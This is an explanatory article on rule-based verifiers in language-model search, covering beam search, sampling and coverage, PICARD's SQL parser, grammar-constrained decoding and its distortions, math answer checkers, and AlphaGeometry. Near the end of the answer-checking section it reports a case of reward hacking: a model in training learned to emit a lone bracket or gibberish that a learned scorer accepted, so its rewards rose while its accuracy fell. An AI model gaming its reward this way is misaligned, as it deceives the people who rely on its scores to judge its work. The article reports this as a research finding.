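# Rule-based verifiers in language-model search: when they improve reliability and when they do not

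## How a language model, a search procedure and a rule-based verifier work together

A rule-based verifier is a deterministic program that accepts or rejects a language model's output by fixed rules. For example, a parser can reject malformed database queries, and a proof checker can reject proofs with gaps. Language models often make such mistakes, but a model that gets a problem wrong on one attempt may get it right on the next. Engineers therefore combine a language model with a search procedure and a verifier. The language model, or generator, proposes steps or whole answers. The search procedure determines how many proposals to request and which to keep, and the verifier removes proposals that break a rule. Researchers also use "verifier" for trained models that grade answers, which are called "learned scorers" here to distinguish them from the deterministic programs.

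### How a model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are.

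The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, because a likely token may lead only to unlikely continuations. The most probable answer may also be a poor one, because a text's probability under the model does not measure whether it is correct. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, describes translation experiments in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string.

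### Beam search

Beam search extends several partial answers side by side. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) traces the method to 1976. Beam search alternates between two phases, which *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) calls expansion and pruning. In expansion, the procedure extends each partial answer in several ways. In pruning, it scores all the extended versions and keeps only the best few; the number it keeps is the beam width. The phases repeat until the answers are complete, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score.

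In classic beam search, each extension is a single token and the score is the probability of the text so far. For reasoning problems, an extension is more often a whole step, such as a line of algebra. In one setting in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) generated 64 candidate steps, kept 8 partial solutions and drew 8 new continuations from each. In both forms, the search never returns to a partial answer it has discarded. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that an answer therefore has to score well at every step, not only at the end.

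A toy task shows what this means for answers that break a rule. The task is to put three talks, A, B and C, into the three slots of a morning, with no repeats. Suppose that the generator has a tendency to repeat itself. For the first slot it gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so a beam of width 2 keeps A and B. After A, the probabilities for the second slot are 0.5 for A again, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. After B, they are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B again and 0.2 for C. Multiplication gives six candidates for two places:

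| First two slots | Score | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | kept | rejected |
| B, B | 0.18 | kept | rejected |
| A, B | 0.15 | dropped | kept |
| A, C | 0.10 | dropped | kept |
| B, A | 0.06 | dropped | dropped |
| B, C | 0.06 | dropped | dropped |

Without a verifier, the two repeats fill the beam. Adding a third talk cannot remove the repeat from either of them, so every programme the search can still reach breaks the rule, and a check at the end would reject them all. With a verifier that deletes repeats before the ranking, "A, B" and "A, C" take their places. If the generator then gives C a probability of 0.4 after "A, B", and B a probability of 0.5 after "A, C", the search finishes with A, B, C at 0.06 and A, C, B at 0.05, and returns A, B, C. Both runs score the same number of candidates and differ only in which ones they keep.

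The check has to come before the ranking. If the procedure had ranked first, the repeats would have taken both places in the beam, and the check would then have removed them and left the beam empty. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) checks first partly for this reason. Its verifier discards invalid steps before a learned scorer grades the rest, which also saves the computation of grading the invalid ones.

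The toy verifier can check unfinished programmes for repeats because adding more talks cannot fix a repeat. The task also requires all three talks to appear, but a verifier that applied this rule after two slots would reject every programme. A check on an unfinished answer, called a prefix check, therefore has to test whether some continuation could still satisfy the rule.

### Repeated sampling

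Repeated sampling is simpler. The system sends the same prompt to the generator repeatedly, with the temperature above zero so that the attempts differ. The generator completes each attempt independently of the others. A verifier then checks the finished answers, and the system returns one that passes, or nothing if the budget runs out first. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem.

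In repeated sampling, an invalid attempt wastes only the compute used on it, because there is no beam in which it could displace a better one. But the generator finishes each attempt even if it went wrong in the first line. Prefix checks can avoid this waste by stopping such attempts early.

### Four places where a verifier can act

A verifier can restrict the choice of next token, check a partial or finished answer, or return an error message for the language model to use in its next attempt.

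A verifier can act on the next token through masking. A parser works out which tokens could legally come next, and the decoding procedure sets the probability of all others to zero before it picks one. For simple patterns, such as the format of a phone number, this takes constant time per token, according to Welleck and colleagues; a data format such as JSON needs a parser that does more computation. When only one token is legal, the system can insert it without running the model. Masking requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. An overly rigid template can also block valid answers that the model would otherwise have produced.

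In the toy example, the verifier pruned partial answers. Pruning requires an answer that comes in steps a program can read, as formal proofs do. In *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026), the proof assistant Isabelle checks every candidate step in a beam search, while a learned scorer affects only the order in which the search considers them.

The simplest way to use a verifier is to accept or reject finished answers, because the generator can be a black box. Welleck and colleagues give the example of sampling strings from a model and discarding any that are not valid JSON. This loop is not guaranteed to end, because the model may keep producing invalid strings.

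A system makes fuller use of a verifier when the generator receives the verifier's error messages. A compiler, for instance, can report where a program fails and the type of error. A procedure that selects among finished programs can use this report only to prefer one program over another, whereas a generator that receives it can rewrite the faulty line. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that returns feedback even before an answer is finished, in the middle of a single line of reasoning. Attempts that build on earlier error messages are no longer independent of one another, which matters for the coverage calculations below.

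### Rules and learned scorers

A rule-based verifier can check only what someone has stated as a rule. A learned scorer can grade things for which nobody has a rule, such as whether a line of algebra is a promising move. One that grades individual steps is called a process reward model. These grades are estimates, and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists their known weaknesses. They are poorly calibrated, they transfer poorly to new subjects, and optimising hard for them tends to find answers that score well but are wrong. These weaknesses do more harm in larger searches. Yu and colleagues compared beam search using a process reward model with repeated sampling, measuring the share of problems for which each method found at least one right solution. On school-level word problems, beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced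 one full solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On harder competition problems, it was nearly 30 points behind at 32 solutions. They also traced failed searches that used another type of learned scorer, and found that between 77% and 89% had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. A rule can prune branches with little computation and without this risk, provided that it rejects only hopeless ones. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats symbolic restrictions as a complement to learned scores.

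### Soundness, completeness and the two kinds of error

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses sets to define two terms from logic, "sound" and "complete", that describe how far to trust a verifier. Let Y be the set of answers that have the property in question, and Z the set of answers that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if Z lies inside Y, so that it never accepts an answer without the property. It is complete if Y lies inside Z, so that it never rejects an answer with the property. An answer in Z but outside Y is a false acceptance, or false positive. An answer in Y but outside Z is a false rejection, or false negative. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and a program that accepts everything is complete.

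All four terms depend on which property the verifier is meant to check. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers, where the only test is whether it returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for every other number passes. The test is sound for checking behaviour on the input 3 but unsound for checking whether the program recognises primes, so accepting this program as a prime recogniser is a false acceptance. The formal statement of what a verifier checks is its specification. A verifier can be sound for its specification even when the specification falls short of what the user wanted.

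A false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. False acceptances make up a larger share of the answers that pass when right answers are rarer. In repeated sampling, a false rejection often just means drawing another sample, but in beam search it can delete the only path to a right answer. The search also fails if the verifier rejects every right answer the generator can produce. Brown and colleagues found a milder version of this in a set of programming-contest problems. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, the test suite failed at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

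Ruling out one kind of error can lead to many more of the other. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves this for a system that has to learn which of a finite list of verifiers to apply. If the system may make both false acceptances and false rejections, its total number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate verifiers. If it must never make a false acceptance, then in the worst case it makes nearly as many false rejections as there are candidates.

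A verifier is complete in the logical sense if it accepts every right answer, but some papers use "completeness" to describe the answer being checked. The "completeness verifier" in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) checks whether the reasoning in a solution justifies its final result, and *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses "completeness" for whether an argument covers every case. A verifier can check either property and still be logically incomplete because it rejects many right answers.

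### Coverage

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is right. Many papers report it as pass@k, with k for the number of candidates. For a single problem and independent attempts it follows from the chance of a single success, p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

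1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model is right on one attempt in ten (p = 0.1) and makes 20 independent attempts (N = 20), the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, is therefore about 88%.

The number of attempts needed rises steeply as p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, falls. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measures a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success, which is −1/ln(1 − p). That is between nine and ten attempts for p = 0.1, and about a thousand for p = 0.001.

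The formula holds for one problem at a time, so it is a mistake to use a whole benchmark's average p in it. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models that both average 0.5 on a single try. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each try, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. After ten tries, the first model's coverage is 99.9% and the second's is still 50%.

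Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when difficulty varies, using the average p in the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, which can be very loose. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was right on 27% of single attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems. With that average, the formula gives nearly 100% coverage after 100 attempts, but the measured coverage was 82.9%, and it took 10,000 attempts to reach 98.44%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why coverage rises so slowly. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but a minority of problems with a tiny p make up most of what remains unsolved, so the average chance of failure falls far more slowly.

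If a single attempt has almost no chance of being correct, repeated sampling is little use. When that chance is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of including a correct answer. Brown and colleagues had the older Pythia models make 10,000 attempts at each of the programming-contest problems, and none produced a correct program. A verifier that only checks finished answers cannot help, because it doesn't change the chance that an attempt is correct. Masking, pruning and error messages can help in principle, because they change what the generator produces next.

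### Coverage and the answer that the user receives

Coverage also doesn't measure how well a system chooses among its answers. Strictly, "best of N" means that the system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Some published "best of N" figures instead count a problem as solved when any of the N answers is right. These figures measure coverage, so they predict what users will receive only if selection is perfect. For mathematics benchmarks, the perfect selector is the answer key, which nobody has for a new problem.

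The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can be very large. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, Brown and colleagues also tried to pick one answer per problem by majority vote or with a learned scorer. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap with a smaller model and 256 attempts per problem, where coverage was 88% but the most common answer was correct for only 45% of problems. A majority vote picks the model's most frequent answer, so when that answer is wrong, more samples only make the vote more likely to pick it. Accuracy can even fall when the total probability of right answers rises, if the leading wrong answer gains more. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) documents this pattern for one sampling method.

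Coverage can also reflect luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. Coverage reached 100% within 8,192 attempts per question, which they attributed largely to the small number of possible answers.

A sound and complete verifier of correctness lets the system return a right answer whenever it has generated one. A verifier that checks a weaker property, such as whether the answer to a physics problem has the correct units, removes only some of the wrong answers, so the system must still choose among those that remain.

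## Database queries: a grammar inside beam search

Companies keep much of their data in relational databases, which organise it in tables. Retrieving it requires a query in SQL, a formal language most employees do not know. Text-to-SQL systems let people ask in ordinary language instead. A language model receives the question and the names of the tables and columns, then writes the query. For "How many singers come from France?", it might write `SELECT count(*) FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'`.

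If a query breaks the rules of SQL or names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error. A rule-based verifier can prevent this with a grammar, which is a formal description of the queries it will accept. The verifier cannot check whether a valid query answers the question, so it would accept a query that counts concerts when the user asked for the number of singers.

Much of the research on this task uses Spider, a Yale University benchmark that has 10,181 questions about 200 databases, according to *PICARD algorithm achieves state-of-the-art performance for text-to-SQL*, by the software company ServiceNow. Researchers usually score systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query. This measure somewhat overstates how often queries are correct, because a wrong query can return the right result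 by coincidence.

### How PICARD checks a query while the model writes it

Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, put an incremental parser inside beam search. They fine-tuned T5 models, a family of language models from Google, on Spider's training questions. The largest had three billion parameters, and 12% of its queries for Spider's development questions caused an error. Earlier systems had prevented such errors with special decoders that developers had to train from scratch. PICARD needs no training and does not change the model.

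A parser reads a query and works out its structure. An incremental parser can read the first few words, save its state and carry on when more words arrive. PICARD uses an incremental parser inside beam search, as ServiceNow's documentation for the code explains. At each step, the generator ranks the possible next tokens for every partial query in the beam. PICARD passes each of the top few tokens (two in the main experiments) to the parser. If the parser cannot continue, PICARD sets the token's score to minus infinity, which keeps it out of the beam. Accepted tokens keep their original scores, and beam search ranks the surviving partial queries as usual. When a proposed token would end the query, the parser checks that the query is complete.

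PICARD has three levels of strictness. The lowest, lexing, checks only individual words, so it catches misspelt keywords and names that are missing from the database. For a question about the phone numbers of dog-kennel staff, one T5 model used the column name `cell_phone` instead of `cell_number`, an error that lexing alone can reject.

The middle level also checks the order of the parts and whether a column belongs to the table named in front of it. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems*, which builds on PICARD, illustrates the parser's work with a partial query containing `count ()`, a syntax error because the brackets are empty.

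The highest level adds checks that Scholak and colleagues call guards. SQL makes these necessary because a query names its columns before its tables. For "What are the makers and models?", a T5 model wrote `select maker, model from car_makers`. Both columns exist, but `car_makers` does not contain both; the right table was `model_list`. After `select maker, model`, the parser cannot yet reject the query, because the right table may still follow. It therefore records that a table with these columns must appear, and rejects the query as soon as it has read a `from` clause without one.

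### What the parser added

The parser raised accuracy for all three sizes of T5. On the development questions, execution accuracy went from 57.9% to 68.4% for the smallest model, from 67.2% to 72.9% for the middle one and from 71.4% to 76.3% for the largest. With the parser, each of the two smaller models beat the next size up without it. When the largest model could also see values from the database, the parser raised its accuracy from 74.4% to 79.3% on the development questions and from 70.1% to 75.1% on Spider's hidden test questions.

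For that last model, the share of unusable queries fell from 12% to 2%. In the remaining 2% of cases, the search found no valid query. The share of right answers rose by only about five percentage points, so many of the replacement queries ran but did not answer the question asked.

The parser also let the T5 models benefit from beam search, which had not improved their accuracy without it. Accuracy rose most between beam widths 1 and 2, and hardly at all beyond 4. Without the parser, invalid partial answers probably took up the places in the beam, as in the scheduling example.

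Scholak and colleagues also found that running the parser only when the generator proposed to end a query still helped, but much less than checking every token. The gap began to close only with large beams. Earlier systems that filtered finished queries had used beams of 16 to 100. With a beam of 4, PICARD took 3.1 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 2.5 seconds without the parser.

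The general name for this technique is grammar-constrained decoding. Most newer systems mask the whole vocabulary instead of checking a few top tokens, and they have reduced the computational overhead further. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that computes in advance which tokens are legal for which parser states. In tests on Java, Go, Python and JSON, the method was nearly as fast as decoding without a grammar.

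### Valid queries that the parser rejects

PICARD's gains depend on its parser accepting the queries that people need. A database engine's own parser accepts everything the engine can run, but PICARD needs one that can stop in the middle of a query and resume, so the team wrote its own. Spider uses the SQLite database engine, and according to ServiceNow's documentation, the team's parser supports only "a subset of the SQLite syntax". The parser is therefore an incomplete verifier in the logical sense, because it rejects some valid SQL.

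This did little visible harm on Spider. In *Domain Adaptation of a State of the Art Text-to-SQL Model*, Manotas, Popescu and colleagues (2023) tried PICARD on three of their own databases at IBM, after further fine-tuning T5 on examples from each. With access to database values, the parser raised execution accuracy from 70.5% to 71.8% on a staff database and from 62.5% to 70.0% on a warehouse database. It cut accuracy from 52.2% to 26.1% on an invoicing database.

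The invoicing questions used terms such as "outstanding", which the company defined by a list of status codes. The correct queries joined these codes with OR inside brackets, which PICARD's parser could not handle. Many of its outputs were incomplete or empty. Manotas and colleagues also rewrote the warehouse queries to use two common functions that convert text to lower case and strip spaces. The model got 57.5% of these right without the parser and 5.0% with it. The test sets were small, with 40 questions for the warehouse and 46 for invoicing, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance.

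Spider's training and development questions contained none of these constructions. A developer who tested PICARD only on Spider would not have found the problem.

A grammar can also be deliberately limited to a single query template. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, observed that staff at a large bank often needed nearly the same query with different names or dates. Their system, TeCoD, turns past queries into templates with gaps for the values. When a new question matches a template, the grammar allows only that query, and the generator fills in the gaps. On recurring questions, TeCoD reached almost 90% execution accuracy, compared with about 60% when similar past queries were given as examples in the prompt. It was also about twice as fast, because most of the query was already fixed.

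A wrong match guarantees a wrong query because the grammar enforces the matched template. TeCoD therefore uses a separate language-inference model to decide whether a template fits, and lets the generator write freely when none does. Several improvements to this matching step raised its accuracy from 73% to 91%. In effect, TeCoD moves the risk of false rejection from the grammar to the component that chooses it.

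### The 2026 Spider experiment

T5 was weak by current standards and often wrote invalid SQL. Later models make fewer such mistakes, so a grammar has less to correct. In *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026) mainly tested whether a small model with a grammar and more search could replace a larger one. They used four sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Instruct models, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, with weights stored at reduced, 4-bit precision.

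Each system answered all 1,034 of Spider's development questions. The grammar covered SQL syntax and the table and column names of each database. The researchers compared two methods at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Beam search used the budget as its width. The other method sampled that number of complete queries under the grammar, ran them all, discarded those that failed and returned a query that gave the most common result. The researchers also ran each model once with greedy decoding and no grammar. The table gives execution accuracy in per cent.

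| Model | Greedy, no grammar | Method with grammar | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.5 | Beam search | 13.9 | 20.3 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| | | Sampling and vote | 11.3 | 15.9 | 20.1 | 24.8 |
| 1.5B | 32.6 | Beam search | 35.1 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| | | Sampling and vote | 29.9 | 34.8 | 40.3 | 45.0 |
| 3B | 47.7 | Beam search | 44.5 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 56.2 |
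| | | Sampling and vote | 44.1 | 46.9 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| 7B | 64.3 | Beam search | 60.0 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| | | Sampling and vote | 60.1 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 64.0 |

Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding, so at that width the runs with and without the grammar differ only in the grammar. It barely changed the smallest model's accuracy. It raised the 1.5B model's from 32.6% to 35.1%, but lowered the 3B model's from 47.7% to 44.5% and the 7B model's from 64.3% to 60.0%. Statistical tests on the paired answers indicate that these last three changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

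The experiment cannot isolate the grammar's effect above a budget of 1, because it includes no beam search without the grammar. The 7B model reached 66.2% with a beam of 4 and the grammar, compared with 64.3% from greedy decoding alone, but a beam of 4 without the grammar might have scored higher or lower than 66.2%. PICARD's T5 models gained nothing from beam search without checking, but they produced many more invalid queries than the 7B model.

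Beam search was significantly more accurate than sampling in 11 of the 16 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. Its largest lead was at 1.5B with a budget of 2, where it scored 48.2% against 34.8%. Earlier work on reasoning problems without a grammar had found the opposite. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick suggest that a grammar removes much of the variety that makes voting work, and that weak models tend to agree on the same wrong result, but they tested neither explanation. The two methods were not compared without the grammar, so the task itself could also be responsible. They tested a third explanation, that the difference came from beam search extending queries past a valid stopping point. The data did not support it, because at widths above 1 beam search hit the length limit no more often than sampling did.

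More search fully made up for using a smaller model in only one of three cases. With a budget of 8, the 0.5B model closed half of its gap to the 1.5B model, and the 3B model closed about three quarters of its gap to the 7B. The 1.5B model overtook the 3B with a budget of only 2, scoring 48.2% against 44.5%. But that comparison overstates the smaller model's advantage, because the grammar had lowered the 3B model's score. Without the grammar, the 3B model scored 47.7% with a single greedy query, so the two were practically level.

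These results come from one run per setting, one model family and one benchmark. Sampling generally did better than beam search in preliminary tests on parts of the question set, and beam search did better only on the full set of 1,034 questions, so small test sets can be misleading on this task.

### Why the grammar hurt the stronger models

With the 7B model, the grammar turned 28 wrong answers into right ones and 73 right answers into wrong ones. With the 3B model, it fixed 25 and broke 58. To find the cause, Chermsirivatana and MacCormick examined the queries that the 3B model wrote differently when the grammar was off. They could test 400 of these grammar-free queries. The grammar rejected all 400, but an independent parser accepted every one that had given the right answer, which showed that the grammar was rejecting valid SQL.

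The grammar could not express `IS NOT NULL`, the usual way to ask for rows in which a value is present. It had no outer joins, which keep rows from one table even if the other has no match. It rejected many of the short names people give to tables within a query. It allowed only a nested query after the keyword `IN`, so it could not express a list of values such as `country IN ('France', 'Spain')`. A model that had written `IN` where a list of countries was needed had to begin a nested query instead, and got stuck repeating itself.

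Most rejections did no harm. With the 7B model, the grammar changed the text of 47.5% of the queries, or about 490, but only 101 of them switched between correct and incorrect. In the other cases, the model wrote a different correct query, or the answer was wrong both with and without the grammar.

The net loss grew from 33 questions at 3B to 45 at 7B, mainly because the larger model had more right answers to lose. Of the questions each model answered correctly without the grammar, the grammar broke about 12% at 3B and 11% at 7B, and it repaired nearly the same number of wrong answers at both sizes. At 1.5B, the grammar repaired more answers than it broke.

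This probably also explains why PICARD had helped a model of similar size. PICARD combined a T5 model fine-tuned on Spider's own queries with a parser written for Spider, so the generator and the grammar used much the same subset of SQL. Qwen2.5-Instruct is a general-purpose model that has seen SQL in many styles. A developer can check for this problem before deployment by running the generator without the grammar on questions with known answers, then listing the correct queries that the grammar rejects.

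### How masking distorts probabilities

Even a complete grammar can make a generator's output worse. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking can change which valid answers the generator tends to produce.

Suppose the generator begins an answer with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations from A are valid, but all of its continuations from B are. If the system let the generator write freely and discarded every invalid answer, the valid answers beginning with A would make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all answers generated, and those beginning with B would make up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. About 8% of the valid answers (0.009 / 0.109) would therefore begin with A, and about 92% with B.

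With masking, the generator still picks A 90% of the time, because both tokens can lead to a valid answer and the mask allows both. The mask then restricts it to the few valid continuations of A, however improbable they are. As a result, sampled answers begin with A about eleven times as often as they should.

The general formula is short. To sample valid answers in the right proportions, the system has to choose each next token with a probability proportional to

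P(token) × c(token),

where P is the generator's own probability for the token, and c is the chance that the generator, writing freely from there, would finish with a valid answer. Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces it with 1 whenever a valid continuation exists and 0 when none does. In the example, c is 0.01 for A, and masking treats it as 1.

They demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral. The prompt asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and without a grammar the model complied about 90% of the time. The researchers then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and whenever it started with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000. With the grammar, only 30% of its answers ended in 1.

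Throwing away invalid answers avoids this distortion but takes more attempts. In the example with A and B, it takes about nine attempts on average to get each valid answer, and the number can be very large for a strict grammar and long answers. Computing c exactly is also impractical, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

Park and colleagues therefore estimate c from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of c to match. If the mask removes the invalid 99% immediately after token A, one visit to that branch lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.01, and the next sample begins with A only about 8% of the time. With enough samples, the proportions provably converge to the right ones, but the first sample is no better than with ordinary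 masking. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two other approaches. Sequential Monte Carlo extends a population of partial answers and resamples it from time to time, while Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises complete answers.

Beam search can also escape from such a branch if accepted tokens keep their original scores, as they do in PICARD. A beam of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first token. If the mask then removes 99% of the probability of what follows A, every continuation of A scores at most 0.009, and a likely continuation of B can overtake them. If the system instead rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 after each mask, branch A keeps its full 0.9, and it is harder for B to overtake it.

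Distortion cannot account for the losses at budget 1 in the Spider experiment, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Masking multiplies the probabilities of all permitted tokens by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The mask can therefore change the output only if the grammar rejects the query that the model would write without it. If the grammar accepts that query, every token in it is permitted and remains the most probable.

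With a complete grammar, such a rejection could never lose a right answer, because the rejected query would have been invalid and failed. The loss of each of the 73 right answers at 7B must therefore have begun with a false rejection. The grammar then pushed the model into continuations to which it assigned low probability, which may resemble the trap that Park and colleagues describe. This reasoning applies only to greedy decoding. With sampling or wider beams, distortion may have contributed, but the experiment did not measure it.

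### Matching mathematical answers to a reference

False rejections are also the main weakness of programs that check mathematical answers. Such a program extracts the final answer from a model's solution, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Developers use these programs to score benchmarks and to reward correct answers during training, but cannot use them for a user's new question, which has no reference answer.

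Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, examined three widely used programs of this kind. They collected solutions from several models on four sets of mathematics problems and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label which were right. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 examples. When the programs checked answers from one of the stronger models, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the right answers, depending on the program and the problem set. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they accepted 35% to 58% of the right answers.

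Many of the rejected answers differed from the reference only in form. In one problem, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the equivalent fraction.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only rejected answers. Another common program, Prime Verifier, had rejected about 226,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, and two larger language models both classified 38.5% of these as correct. That figure is a share of rejected answers, so it is not the program's false-rejection rate, which would be a share of all correct answers, including those it accepted. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

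The reliability of answer-checking programs also depends on their settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit that tested four configurations on the same set of answers, which had been rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. According to the survey, programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while unit tests for code mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

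In mathematics, the share of right answers that are falsely rejected rises with stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that one of the programs accepted an average of 92% of right answers from two models trained for long reasoning, and a clearly higher share from weaker models. They attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve, and whose answers are more complicated to compare. In the Spider experiment, the grammar broke a similar share of right answers at 3B and 7B, and the loss grew because the 7B model produced more right answers.

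This evidence compares different models, so it does not show that the false-rejection rate rises as a single model improves in training. Gupta and Joshi call such a rise a hypothesis for programs that use a reference answer. Xu and colleagues found that about half of the problems had produced at least one false rejection by the end of training, but that count is cumulative, so it would rise even if the rate stayed constant.

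During training, a false rejection means that a correct solution earns no reward. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the problems, although every attempt was actually wrong on only 35%. The model could learn nothing from the problems where every attempt was marked wrong, because all of its attempts received the same reward. A common remedy is to have a learned scorer recheck the rejected answers. Using a small general-purpose model as the scorer, Huang and colleagues raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

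A learned scorer, however, brings back the risk of accepting wrong answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model to judge answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained with this scorer had learned to produce a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the scorer accepted as correct. The model's rewards jumped while its actual accuracy fell. Another learned scorer, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, did not fail this way in the same kind of training.

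## Olympiad geometry: a language model proposes points and a deduction engine proves

In the database systems, the rule-based program could reject queries but not write them. Systems for olympiad geometry use a more capable program, called a deduction engine. It derives facts about a diagram by fixed rules and can prove many theorems without a language model. The language model helps when the rules alone are not enough to prove the theorem.

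The problems come mostly from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Many need an auxiliary construction, an extra point, line or circle that the problem does not mention. A deduction engine only derives facts about objects already in the diagram, so it cannot add new objects. Infinitely many additions are possible, but few of them help.

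### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system. The paper illustrates it with the simple theorem that if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, then its angles at B and C are equal.

In the illustration, the engine starts from AB = AC and derives everything it can without reaching the goal. The language model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can now also use the facts that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and AD is shared. They are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. If D had not been enough, the model would have proposed another point and the engine would have run again.

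The engine has two parts. The deductive database holds geometric rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one" and applies them wherever they fit. The algebraic part handles sums of angles, lengths and ratios, which such rules cover poorly. It writes each equality as a linear equation and uses Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, to find new equalities. For example, it finds that b = d from a − b = b − c and a − d = d − c, since b and d both lie halfway between a and c. The engine takes logarithms to make equations between ratios linear, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

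The two parts exchange results until neither can add a new fact. The full set of facts at that point is the deduction closure. If it contains the goal, the engine traces back through the facts that led to the goal and prints them as a proof.

The engine thus does much of the solving. It also serves as the search's verifier, because it accepts a set of constructions when the closure contains the goal. An added point leaves the original figure unchanged, so a useless suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false theorem provable. However, the engine is incomplete, so a theorem may be true and provable with other points or rules even if the goal is missing from the closure.

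Because of this incompleteness, the engine's failure to find a proof does not justify pruning an attempt from the beam search. PICARD's parser can discard a partial query because no continuation could repair it, but when the geometry engine fails after one construction, a second might still complete the proof. AlphaGeometry therefore ranks failed attempts by the language model's scores and extends the best ones. In the main experiment, the beam width was 512, the model proposed 32 constructions for each attempt in the beam, and the search went up to 16 constructions deep. A pool of 10,000 processors ran the engine.

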